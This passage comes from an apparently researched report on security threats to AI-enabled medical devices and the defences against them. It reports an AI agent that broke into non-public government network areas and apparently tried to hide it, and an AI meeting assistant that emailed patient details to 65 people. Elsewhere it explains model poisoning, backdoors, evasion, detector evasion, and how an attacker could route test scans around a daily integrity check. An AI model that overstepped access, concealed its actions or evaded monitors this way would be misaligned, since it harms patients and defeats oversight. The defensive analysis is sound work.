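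The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is a poor guide to concentration because it counts products rather than installations. A few widely used products could account for most of the scans. Aidoc's software reaches about 16 times as many hospitals as the imaginary CT service, although those hospitals may not all use the same product or depend on one cloud system.

Change Healthcare shows how such dependence can grow without attracting much attention. According to the American Hospital Association, the company was the main source of more than 100 functions that keep American health care running. A hospital that looked only at its own contract would have known that the company processed its claims, but not that its pharmacy, its insurers and the hospital across town relied on the same company.

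Concentration can also shift from device vendors to the cloud providers they rent from, where hospitals are less likely to see it. After the 2021 attack, Elekta sped up the transfer of its customers to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which its *Digital Product Security* page lists as the basis of its cloud products. Chase and colleagues point manufacturers to security guidance for three large clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's, so a competitor of Elekta's may well rent from Microsoft too.

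### Are central services safer?

People who favour central services reply that a large provider can defend a system far better than a hospital can. In a brochure for its new cloud, Elekta (2022) advertises 3,500 security experts and more than $1 billion of investment in security research, figures that come from Microsoft and that no hospital could match. Chase and colleagues partly agree, and add that cloud providers offer tools for finding weaknesses and managing passwords. Manufacturers can also run their programs on stripped-down operating systems, which give intruders fewer ways in.

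Cloud services can also be fixed faster. The manufacturer can correct a flaw once and protect every customer the same day, while hospitals may take months to update their own machines. The CrowdStrike failure involved software installed on many separate computers. The company could not repair the crashed ones over the internet, so hospital staff had to go to each computer and fix it by hand.

These are strong arguments, but they have limits. Microsoft's budget reflects the effort it puts into defence, not how often its defences fail. Much of that effort protects the layers that Microsoft runs, but the intruder at Elekta got in with a valid login. Chase and colleagues also point out that cloud systems are more exposed, because more of the device sits outside the hospital and on the internet. Bad updates can also spread as quickly as good ones. CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed computers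 with an update meant to protect them.

Comparing four radiotherapy departments described by Pinkham and Harrison gives some idea of whether a hospital recovers faster when it runs its own system. In two cases attackers hit Elekta's cloud, and in the other two malware hit the hospital itself.

| Department | Where MOSAIQ ran | Treatment resumed | Record system working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale New Haven, 2021 | Elekta's cloud | From day 2 | New local server, days 13 to 20 |
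| Thomas Jefferson, 2021 | Elekta's cloud | Half of patients within 48 hours | After 2.5 weeks, fully after 4.5 |
| Small department, about 20 patients a day, 2021 | Hospital's own server | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| University of Vermont, 2020 | Hospital's own network | Urgent patients after 2 to 4 days | New server, days 9 to 22 |

The small department did best because it had a clean backup from the night before the attack, though a few new patients still waited two weeks while staff rebuilt the planning system. Vermont ran its own system and took about as long as Yale. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but they don't clearly show that a cloud customer waits longer than a hospital whose own network has failed. The main difference was how many sites stopped at once. Each hospital attack shut down radiotherapy at one centre, which could ask its neighbours for help, while the second Elekta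 outage disrupted about 42 sites across the country.

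## What attackers have done so far and what they would gain

The attacks on Elekta and Change Healthcare stopped systems from working. In 2026 other intruders wiped the office computers of the device maker Stryker and took over a university server on which researchers can train medical-imaging models. None of these four incidents is a confirmed case of someone deliberately changing the output of a medical AI system in clinical use. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found such advanced attacks in health care.

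Most of the evidence about attacks on medical models comes from laboratories. The Asan study and CT-GAN show what an attacker could do under the researchers' conditions. A newly discovered flaw in a hospital's software shows how an attacker could get in, though nobody may ever use it. Neither kind of evidence shows whether anyone wants to harm patients this way. The real attacks are better evidence of that, even though they had other aims.

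### The attack on a server that trains imaging models

The attack on the university came closest to a medical model. It involved MONAI Label, a free server program that research teams use to label scans and train models, which is separate from the MONAI software library. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), hackers with suspected links to China used AI agents to find a previously unknown flaw in how the program stored uploaded files. The program did not require a login by default, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could exploit the flaw.

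Amazon's security researchers could reconstruct the attack because the operator had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. The operator chose the targets and asked the agents to gain access, and the agents picked their own methods, many of which failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another that tried more than 30,000 login combinations. Against MONAI Label, the agents needed about 11 minutes to get from mapping the program's functions to writing files on the server. They gained full control in a later session, as Reed points out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* (2026), although one headline reported that this also took 11 minutes.

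An intruder with full control of such a server could relabel scans and poison any model later trained on them. The Hacker News does not mention any altered labels, models or clinical results. The server was at a university, so an altered model would have harmed patients only if someone had later used it in their care. Amazon linked the attack to China with moderate confidence but did not establish that a government was behind it.

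The maintainers put a correction into the public source code on 19 October, but the first corrected version that users could install came out on 22 November, according to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). During those 34 days, anyone who read the correction could have worked out the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA then gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. On 25 November, another version fixed two more critical flaws in the same program.

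### Stryker

Stryker makes hospital equipment such as defibrillators and ambulance cots. On 11 March 2026 an intruder used Microsoft Intune, which lets a company manage all its machines from one place, to wipe Stryker's laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. In a letter to customers, Stryker (2026) said the attack was not ransomware and affected only its internal Microsoft systems.

Handala, a group backed by Iran, took credit for the attack on Stryker. According to MassDevice, the group claimed to have shut offices in 79 countries and erased data from more than 200,000 systems, though attackers have reason to exaggerate. The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping, and Stryker did not report that its factories were fully back to normal until 9 April.

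It is less clear whether the attack affected patients. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) told hospitals that it had not affected any product, "connected or otherwise". But RTTNews' *cyberattack disrupts systems at medical device maker stryker* says the attack reportedly affected Lifenet, which sends heart tracings from ambulances to hospitals. Both accounts could be true if, for example, some customers cut their connections to Stryker as a precaution. Either way, a hospital that doesn't receive the tracing has less time to prepare for a patient with a heart attack. This would be a loss of availability, but neither account describes a false tracing.

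### Flaws in imaging software

Hospitals use IntelePACS to store and view scans. In November 2026 the FDA issued a Class 2 recall of the program, its middle category of seriousness, because of a security flaw. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, explains that an attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete studies, and lock out legitimate users. Hospitals can keep using the program, but the manufacturer, Intelerad, has told them to restrict access while it prepares a fix. Yesil does not report that anyone has exploited the flaw.

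An intruder who used this flaw could change a scan before it reached an AI-enabled device, without needing to know which device would receive it. As with CT-GAN, the radiologist would see the same false scan that the device received.

Other imaging products have had similar flaws. GE HealthCare recalled a series of image viewers that could expose login details on the user's workstation. Radiology Business' *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers* quotes the FDA's warning that an unauthorized person could exploit the flaw to "manipulate data". The company also recalled servers that work with some of its CT scanners, according to Radiology Business' *GE HealthCare recalls certain CT systems due to 'security vulnerability'*. In November 2026, JVN (2026), a Japanese database of software flaws, listed several flaws in INFINITT, another hospital image archive,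 that let an intruder run their own code. These familiar kinds of weakness support the ordinary-security view. They also show that attackers could plausibly gain the access that many attacks on imaging models require.

### What each kind of attacker would gain

Extortion works only if the victim knows about the attack. Ransomware is obvious at once, and a hospital that cannot treat its patients has a strong reason to pay. A secretly altered model earns an extortionist nothing until they reveal it, and the hospital can then switch it off and go back to reading scans in order of arrival.

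The threat would be worse if it concerned past results. Suppose an attacker proves that three of last year's results were false and says there are more. A hospital that had used the model on 50,000 scans might have to reread them all, which would take more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each. But the attacker could make the same threat by changing a few written reports instead. Ransomware therefore remains the better choice for most extortionists, and changing records would probably be the next best.

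People who commit billing fraud are usually doctors or clinic staff who already have legitimate access, so ransomware is no use to them. Their easiest method is to write a worse finding in the record, which they are entitled to edit. Altering the image makes sense only if the insurer runs its own model on it instead of relying on the clinic's finding. If a clinic charges $300 to remove a mole and the insurer's model would reject 200 of its claims a year because the moles look harmless, altering the photographs to get all 200 approved would bring in $60,000 a year.

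That is an advantage over a changed record, but the insurer keeps the photographs and might check years of old claims once it has software that can detect the alterations. The fraud can also harm patients, who may undergo surgery they don't need or end up with a false diagnosis in their records.

Someone who wants to harm one person has little reason to poison a model, because that would also affect strangers unless the attacker added a trigger to limit the effect to the target. Altering the person's scan is more precise, but the attacker has to know when the scan will take place, and a doctor may still see a tumour that the alteration was meant to hide. Deleting a drug allergy from the person's record is more direct, and if the person wears an insulin pump, a false glucose reading or a forged command would be even more direct.

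Attacking the model is less likely to raise suspicion than changing a patient's record. Record systems usually log who changed an entry, while a bleed missed because of an attack looks like one of the 3% that the CT service misses anyway. A murderer who cared more about avoiding suspicion than about certain success might choose to attack the model.

A state that wants to cause visible disruption can do what Handala did at Stryker. The group needed no medical knowledge, and it could claim the result the same day. Hidden misdiagnoses would not have given it any publicity. A government preparing for a future conflict can wait for years and doesn't need to earn money from the attack, so a backdoor in a shared AI service could be worth the effort. The backdoor would be hard to control, however, since the same model might serve the attacker's allies or its own citizens. Shutting hospitals down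 at a chosen moment may also be more useful than wrong diagnoses spread over a year. Covert sabotage is probably the strongest motive for attacking a shared model, but outsiders know less about attackers' plans for it than for any other motive.

### Damage by AI agents without an attacker

An AI agent can cause harm while trying to do its job. In 2024 a meeting assistant made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) also describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching public health spending in Australia in the summer of 2026, broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the national health programme. The agent appeared to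 try to hide what it had done.

Both cases involved private information rather than treatment, but the same mistakes would matter more if the agent could change records or settings. Experts told Bettelheim that agents with broad access could end up changing doctors' orders. An agent told to reduce unnecessary alerts from the CT service could also raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9. The result would be the same as an integrity attack, although nobody had intended one. Comparing this with ransomware or a changed record makes no sense, because the agent isn't choosing a way to do harm.

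Hospitals may not know which AI agents they have. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. In the same survey, 28% of organisations already had agents in regular use and 44% were testing them. Imprivata has a commercial interest in the problem, and the 72% figure covers harmless note-taking tools as well as agents that can act. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) also links unapproved AI to data breaches and reports that security teams are too stretched to monitor all of it.

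### What the absence of known cases shows

The motives give one explanation for the lack of a confirmed case, which is that most attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Another is that nobody would recognise such an attack. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. If *N* attacks have taken place and each has a chance *q* of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is

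(1 − *q*)^*N*.

The table shows how many attacks it would take to push that chance below 5%.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If half of all attacks on models were discovered, the absence of known cases would be good evidence that there had been hardly any, but if only one in a hundred were, there could easily have been dozens. Ransomware attacks are far more likely to be discovered, because the attackers have to contact the victim to get paid. Comparing the number of known attacks of each kind therefore exaggerates how much rarer attacks on models are.

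Nobody has measured *q*, but regulators' records give one reason to think it is low for attacks on a few patients. Jung and Son point out that adverse-event databases use categories as coarse as "computer software problem", which makes it hard to trace a failure to a particular part of the software. A frozen screen and a tampered model could be filed under the same code. Recall notices can be just as brief. For a GE HealthCare product recalled in July 2026, the FDA gives the reason as "Security Vulnerability" and the cause as "Software design". Reporting duties also depend largely on harm to a patient, so many suspicious errors never reach these databases.

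Ordinary bugs can also produce wrong results that look like tampering, so a doctor who saw an odd value would reasonably suspect a bug first.

To prove tampering, an investigator would want the exact image the model received, the model version, the cut-off and the original score. With a locked model, they could rerun the case, and a different score would mean something had changed. Hospitals normally keep the scan, but they probably rarely keep the resized copy that went into the model or a record of which version produced the answer, particularly if the model runs in the manufacturer's cloud. Without these, the investigator cannot tell whether the approved model would have made the same mistake.

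The whole campaign behind the MONAI Label attack might have stayed secret if its operator had put a password on the control panel.

The lack of known cases is considerable evidence that attackers are not already making medical AI fail on a large scale, because hundreds of extra missed bleeds would be difficult to hide for long. It does very little to rule out an insider who altered a handful of scans.

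### How AI has changed the cost of an attack

The attack on MONAI Label also shows how AI can reduce the human effort a break-in takes. A person might give up after spending 16 hours on a failed attempt, but an operator who has left the work to agents loses little time and can try another target. *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services* (Cerrudo, 2026) describes a similar system that exposed emergency records and also targeted universities, financial firms and government systems. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that "agentic offensive operations are already happening".

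As attacks get cheaper, attackers can profit from less valuable targets. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds. If each attempt takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, a success has to be worth $250,000 for the attacker to break even. If agents can make an attempt for $100, a success only has to be worth $5,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a small hospital or a research group's server could become worth attacking even though it holds nothing especially valuable.

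Defenders have to find and fix each flaw on every machine that has it. In November 2026 US hospitals were checking for intrusions and installing fixes for a flaw in Java, a widely used programming system. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said the task was to "patch before they hack", according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). Staff had to search internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs. The association knew of no harm to hospital operations beyond the work itself, and Inquisitr does not link the flaw to AI. But if AI tools find such flaws more often, hospitals will have to repeat this work more often, with security teams already short of time and money.

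The MONAI Label case is weaker evidence that AI has made it easier to corrupt a medical model unnoticed. The agents exploited a well-known type of programming mistake in a program that didn't require a login. Changing the right labels on the right scans and getting the resulting model through validation is a different task, which the operator did not ask them to do. Current models could probably help with parts of it, such as writing a believable false report. For now, easier break-ins help every attacker who needs access to a hospital's systems, and those who only want to steal or encrypt files can profit from that access immediately.

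## Which protections work

Attackers usually have to break into a computer before they can swap a model's weights, raise its cut-off or alter a scan on its way to the model. Measures that keep intruders out therefore block many attacks on models too. They don't stop a contractor who mislabels scans, a patch on a camera lens or a letter with hidden text, because these arrive by permitted routes. Protecting against those attacks requires a model that is harder to fool, or arrangements that limit the harm when someone fools it.

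### Ordinary security

Network separation puts the scanners, the image archive and the gateway on a separate part of the hospital's network, behind a firewall that allows only the connections they need. An intruder who has taken over an office computer can't reach the archive directly. Separation would not have stopped the small computer that the CT-GAN team connected next to a scanner, because it was already behind the firewall. Encrypting the images and requiring the machines to verify each other's identity would probably have stopped it.

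Strong authentication makes a stolen password less useful by also requiring something the thief lacks, such as a code from the owner's phone. The intruder at Elekta used compromised login details, and MONAI Label did not require a login by default. Hospitals have a reason to be lenient with patients' records, because clinicians may need them in an emergency. Preuveneers told Zorz that hospitals use "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record at once and leaves the audit until afterwards, and that staff work around controls that get in their way. But ward staff don't need to change a triage model's cut-off in an emergency, so manufacturers can restrict access to a model's settings much more tightly than hospitals restrict access to records. In its June guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council calls for more than one person to authorize high-impact actions when someone pauses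 or disables an AI system.

A signed update lets a device check where a file came from. The manufacturer's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one of the model's weights changes, and signs it with a secret key. The device computes the hash again from the file it received, checks the signature with the matching public key, and refuses the file if the check fails. This blocks an intruder who swaps the weights on an update server. It fails if the intruder steals the key or alters the model before the manufacturer signs it, as intruders did with SolarWinds' network software.

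Manufacturers can keep similar records for training data, noting where each scan came from and who labelled it, with a fingerprint of the scan and its label. If someone changes the label later, the fingerprint no longer matches. If a contractor gives a false label at the start, the record will still be valid, but the manufacturer can use it later to find every scan that contractor labelled and retrain without them.

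A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. It shortens the search for affected products when someone announces a flaw, but it doesn't block attacks. A manufacturer that reads about the unsafe versions of MONAI can look up which of its products contain them. Chase and colleagues want the list for a cloud device to include its virtual machines and the cloud provider's own services. In its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026), the Health Sector Coordinating Council also asks manufacturers which functions use AI and which outside models they depend on. A hospital with such lists could discover that three of its products call the same foundation model.

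### Slow patching

Hospitals often install fixes late. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had corrected 59 days earlier. A hospital usually can't change a scanner's software itself. It has to wait for the manufacturer to test and release the fix, then take the scanner out of use to install it. Some equipment never gets a fix because the manufacturer no longer supports it.

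The April guide suggests contract terms for AI products: 30 days' notice of ordinary updates, 72 hours' notice of security patches, a trial in a test environment, and a right for the hospital to delay or reject an update. A trial might catch a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, but while a security patch is being tested, the hospital stays exposed to the known flaw it fixes. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so staff need to check them afterwards. For the CT service, the right to reject an update is of little use unless the manufacturer keeps the old version running.

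The usual advice for a device that nobody can patch, as in the headline of the interview by Zorz, is to change everything around it. In practice this mostly means separating the device from the rest of the network and monitoring its traffic. A scanner that has sent images to the same archive for years is fairly easy to monitor because any new connection stands out.

### Training on adversarial inputs

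Adversarial training, the usual way to harden a model, alters each training image as an attacker would and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, give the aim as

choose the weights that minimise the average of [the largest error(*x* + *d*) for any allowed *d*],

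where *x* is again the image and *d* the attacker's changes. The software approximates the worst *d* with the same small steps that an attacker takes, and each step costs about as much computing as an ordinary training step.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested this on five public medical image datasets. They allowed changes of up to 0.016 per pixel and used ten steps, which made training take about ten times as much computation. Ordinary models classified almost no images correctly under attack. The table shows the accuracy of the hardened models, with each diagnosis or tissue type weighted equally.

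| Images | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scans | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Organs on CT | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% for colon tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% for retinal scans.

Another of their experiments helps to explain this drawback. The researchers altered training images so that an ordinary model would give a randomly chosen wrong answer, then labelled each image with that answer. Every image would look mislabelled to a radiologist. Yet a new model trained only on these images scored 81.6% on unaltered chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. The faint patterns that attackers exploit evidently carry real information about disease, and a hardened model largely stops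 using them.

With these figures, the earlier calculation of when hardening pays can allow for attacks that still succeed. If attackers target a share *p* of the colon images, the two models make equally many errors when

88.6 × (1 − *p*) = 76.1 × (1 − *p*) + 57.5 × *p*,

which gives *p* ≈ 18%. No hospital is likely to face attacks on that scale. If an error caused by an attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, hardening would pay once attackers targeted about 0.2% of images.

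Hardening can also help when nobody is attacking. On retinal images with added blur, noise and similar faults, the hardened model scored 60.9% and the ordinary one 27.7%. The chest X-ray model did not benefit. However, Mouton and colleagues had not tried the cheaper remedy of training the ordinary models to cope with such faults. They also shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a clinical scan, so the size of the loss may differ on real devices.

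Two other studies found little or no loss from adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports no statistically significant drop, but its model judges the quality of CT images rather than diagnosing patients. Martínez-Martínez's team combined adversarial training with artificial variations in the images, including changes in contrast. They report that this method resisted attacks better than six others on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, and was highly accurate on unaltered images. They tested it with the same kind of attack they had used in training, run for 20 steps instead of seven, whereas Mouton's team used a stronger combination of attacks.

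An attacker who knows about the hardening can make larger changes than the training allowed for. The 2026 attack on vision-language models changed background pixels by up to about 0.06, roughly four times Mouton's limit. A visible patch also exceeds the limit, and a forged tumour isn't an adversarial input.

### Detectors, filters and red teams

A detector leaves the model alone and looks for signs that someone has altered the image, often in the model's internal calculations. A denoiser tries to remove the alteration before the model sees it. As Martínez-Martínez and colleagues point out, neither gives any guarantee when it misses a change. An attacker who can study the detector can include it in the calculation and choose *d* to

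maximise error(*x* + *d*) − *c* × suspicion(*x* + *d*),

where suspicion is the detector's score and *c* sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The detectors that could nearly always pick out the altered image from a pair in 2019 did not face this attack in that comparison.

False alarms are the other problem. A detector might catch 98% of altered scans and wrongly stop 2% of genuine ones. If attackers had altered 100 scans in a million, it would catch 98 of them and stop about 20,000 genuine scans, or about 200 false alarms for each altered scan caught. Staff would soon ignore it. It might still be useful for checking old insurance claims, where nobody is waiting for the result.

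A filter can search the letters and notes a language model receives for text that looks like an instruction. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends keeping the developer's instructions separate from patients' data and checking the output before it enters a record. Searching for instructions misses false notes that contain none, like those in the tests on medical exam questions. Output filters can catch some of these errors, as the knowledge-graph filter did with false medical claims, but a false statement such as "no bleeding seen" is an ordinary sentence that passes any check of form. Chase and colleagues say that such guardrails can't guarantee control over a model, and that many attacks target systems that already have them.

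Restricting what the model can do seems more dependable. An agent that drafts notes doesn't need permission to order drugs, and if its account lacks that permission, nothing written in a letter can make it place an order. The hospital's record system enforces this rule, so it works even when an attack on the model fully succeeds. The April guide likewise recommends that AI suggest changes to medication but not carry them out. Staff then have to approve the orders, which takes up some of the time saved, and a tired doctor may approve a bad one.

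In red-team testing, specialists attack a system before real attackers do. The council's June guide recommends it for higher-risk systems before release, after significant updates and at least once a year. Chase and colleagues recommend doing some of it by hand, because experts notice odd behaviour that automated tests miss. Red-team testing works well for prompt injection, where a tester can try hundreds of letters in a day, but badly for backdoors, because there are too many possible triggers to try. A mark of only 4 by 4 grey pixels can take 256^16 forms, or about 3 × 10^38, before counting its possible positions in the image. A backdoor may also respond to marks that merely resemble its trigger, which makes the search easier, but failing to find a backdoor does not show that the model has none.

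### A daily test with known cases

Locking a model makes it possible to test it repeatedly against a fixed dataset, as Chase and colleagues note. This simple check can reveal many changes to the model. The June guide calls for tests after each update, but an intruder could change the model secretly between updates, so the test should also run every day.

For the CT service, the manufacturer could choose 100 head scans with bleeding and 100 without. If the approved version flags 97 of the first group and wrongly flags two of the second, the manufacturer records those 99 flags and all 200 scores. Every night, a program sends the same scans through the same gateway as patients' scans and compares the results with the recorded ones. A single missing flag is a reason to investigate, because the scans never change and a locked model gives them the same scores, apart from tiny differences between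 computers. Ordinary monitoring has to allow for chance, because each month brings different patients.

If an altered model changes the answer for a share *f* of bleeds, the chance that at least one of *n* test bleeds reveals it is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

An attacker who lowers the detection rate from 97% to 90% changes about 7% of the answers. With 100 test bleeds, the chance of catching this on the first night is 99.9%. If the attacker changes only 1% of the answers, the chance falls to 63%. Comparing scores as well as flags is much more likely to catch the change, because different weights normally shift almost every score a little.

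| What the attacker did | Scores on test scans | Flags on test scans | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the model with one that misses half of all bleeds | Change | About half disappear | Yes |
| Raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 | Stay the same | Some disappear | Yes, by comparing flags |
| Installed a version with a backdoor after approval | Change slightly | Stay the same | Only by comparing scores |
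| Planted a backdoor before approval | Stay the same | Stay the same | No |
| Altered one patient's scan | Stay the same | Stay the same | No |

The test can't detect a backdoor planted before approval because the reference scores come from the model that contains it. As long as none of the 200 scans carries the trigger, the scores will match every night. The manufacturer also has to record new reference scores after each genuine update, so an attacker inside the update pipeline could get a bad model accepted as the new standard.

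An attacker who knows about the test can recognise the 200 scans and send them to the approved model while patients' scans go to the altered one. To make this harder, the manufacturer could draw each night's scans at random from a larger secret collection and mix them with patients' scans. Hospitals could also submit old scans of their own, marked as tests in the hospital's systems so that staff don't mistake them for current patients' scans.

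How often the model is tested also matters. The 100 hospitals together see about 100 bleeds a day. A model that misses half of them would miss about 50 in the 24 hours between tests, instead of the usual three. Hourly tests would reduce the extra misses to about two.

Language models are harder to test this way because their answers can vary from run to run. A manufacturer would have to run each case several times and look for a shift in the share of correct answers. Such a shift could still reveal that the owner of a foundation model had changed it. An adaptive model's scores are supposed to change, so only a clear drop in accuracy would suggest a problem.

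### Limiting the harm from a wrong answer

Some protections, such as limits on an insulin pump's dose, work even when nobody knows that the model is wrong. For the CT service, a radiologist could read every emergency head scan within 30 minutes of its arrival, whether or not the service has flagged it. A patient whose bleed the service missed, and who would have waited an hour behind flagged scans, would then wait half as long. Some flagged patients would wait slightly longer.

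Using a second AI service from another supplier catches errors and exposes tampering. If a hospital sees 30 bleeds a month and each service independently misses 3%, the second service would catch about one confirmed bleed a month that the first missed. If an attacker made the first service miss half, that number would rise to about 15. But the hospital pays for two services and gets more false alarms. If each service wrongly flags 2% of healthy scans and their errors are independent, together they flag about 4%. The method fails if both services use the same foundation model, or if someone forged the scan before either service received it.

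Logs let hospitals correct past results. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends keeping every version of a model that has been used, with its settings, and storing its outputs in the medical record when they informed a decision. A hospital that had kept 50,000 suspect scans and their outputs could rerun all the scans on the approved model, and radiologists would need to reread only those with a different result. If 1% differed, rereading them would take about 42 hours, instead of more than 4,000 for the full set. The logs must be stored where the intruder can't edit them, and rerunning the scans doesn't help if the approved version contained the fault.

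A fallback mode keeps care going when the cloud is down. Chase and colleagues suggest that devices store what they need locally, and that manufacturers keep backups in several places and require their cloud providers to have contingency plans. The two guides also suggest returning to an earlier, trusted version of the model and running drills in which staff work without the system. For the CT service, the fallback is to read scans in order of arrival. Radiotherapy departments need local copies of each patient's plan and the record of doses already given, as the Elekta attack showed.

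A good fallback also makes the daily test more useful, because staff who can manage without the CT service can switch it off as soon as one flag goes missing and find out why later. Without a fallback, they will be tempted to keep using a model they have reason to distrust.

### Who can apply them

| Hospital | Device manufacturer | Cloud or foundation model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks and strong logins | Adversarial training and detectors | Security of the underlying computers |
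| Its own known cases | Records of training data, signed updates | Records of the foundation model's training data |
| Waiting-time limit, second reader, drills | Patches and component lists | Notice of changes to the model |
| Restricted permissions for agents | Old model versions and output logs | Access to old model versions |

Hospitals control most of the measures that limit harm, while only manufacturers and providers can make the model itself harder to corrupt. The council's guides therefore suggest contract terms under which manufacturers would, for example, report security incidents within 24 to 48 hours and help investigate them. Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight* describes similar advice from Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share information about threats. Health-ISAC said in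 its July report that traditional supplier checks were no longer sufficient for AI.

These guides are voluntary, and they recommend practices without measuring how well they work. A large hospital group may be able to insist on the suggested contract terms, but a small hospital has less bargaining power, and the April guide lists one-sided contracts among the risks. Under the June guide, hospitals with few resources can rely on the manufacturer's evidence of independent red-team tests, plus some targeted checks of local connections. If the manufacturer lets it submit test cases, such a hospital could still send 20 old scans through the CT service each week and compare the flags with the previous week's.

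## What regulators in the United States require

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guides are not legally binding, and neither is much of what the FDA publishes about AI and security. Manufacturers must obey the laws Congress passes and the regulations the FDA writes under them. In its guidance, the FDA explains what its reviewers would like to see. Manufacturers can meet the law in another way, but those that ignore the guidance should expect questions and delays. Draft guidance carries less weight, and the FDA uses discussion papers only to ask for opinions.

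| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, on cyber devices | December 2022 | Law |
| Rules on quality systems, injury reports and recalls | Various | Binding regulations |
| Postmarket cybersecurity guidance | December 2016 | Advice |
| Guidance on change plans for AI-enabled devices | August 2025 | Advice on plans that the law allows |
| Premarket cybersecurity guidance | 3 February 2026 | Advice |
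| Guidance on AI-enabled device software | January 2025 | Draft advice |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | August 2026 | Questions for comment |

### Section 524B

Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through a "510(k)" submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the product is a cyber device, section 524B requires the manufacturer to submit security information as well. The CT service clearly qualifies, because it is software that receives scans over the internet. An insulin pump that works without a network probably qualifies too, since the FDA takes a broad view of the ability to connect and counts Bluetooth and USB ports.

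The law requires three main things of the manufacturer:

- a plan to find and fix security flaws after the device is on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, with regular patches for known flaws and faster ones for critical flaws
- a software bill of materials covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

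The FDA takes "related systems" to include things the manufacturer controls outside the device, such as update servers. So the CT manufacturer is responsible for the security of its cloud system even though it rents the computers. The agency took a similar approach before this law existed, when it recorded the 2021 cloud outage as a recall of Elekta's product.

Section 524B does not mention AI. It requires a list of software components, but whether that list must include a file of learned weights is debatable. The section applies only to submissions made since 29 March 2023, so it does not cover devices authorized earlier unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new submission. Many of the scanners now in hospitals probably predate the law.

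### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

The more detailed premarket guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, calls for a threat model, diagrams of how data and commands move through the system, a security risk assessment, and test results, including those from specialists who tried to break in. The Congressional Research Service notes that the February 2026 version deals with device security in general and only partly with the requirements of section 524B.

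Two of its recommendations are relevant to disputes between the three views. The first is that manufacturers should judge a flaw by how easily someone could exploit it rather than by how often attacks have happened, because past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. This approach doesn't require the share of predictions under attack, which Raff's formula needs and nobody knows. But it may lead manufacturers to spend money defending against attacks that never happen.

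Second, the FDA asks in its guidance for a "multi-patient harm view", which explains how one attack could hurt many patients and how the system would prevent it. For the CT service, this would cover an intruder who raises the cut-off at all 100 hospitals. So the FDA already asks about the danger stressed in the shared-dependence view, but one product at a time. If three manufacturers rent from the same cloud provider, each describes only its own customers. FDA reviewers could in principle compare the three submissions, but a hospital would not normally see any of them.

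The older guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), covers flaws found after sale. It classes a risk as controlled if the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low, and as uncontrolled otherwise. The manufacturer should tell customers about an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and deliver a fix within 60. Most routine security patches don't need FDA review before release.

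### Seven threats in a draft

The FDA's most specific advice about attacks on models is in a draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It names seven threats:

| Threat | What an attacker does |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Puts false or altered data into the training set |
| Model inversion or stealing | Uses the model's answers to infer details about it or to copy it |
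| Model evasion | Alters an input so that the model classifies it wrongly |
| Data leakage | Gets at private training or patient data |
| Overfitting | Makes the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data |
| Model bias | Manipulates the data to make errors worse for some patients, or plants a backdoor that does so |
| Performance drift | Changes the incoming data so that accuracy declines |

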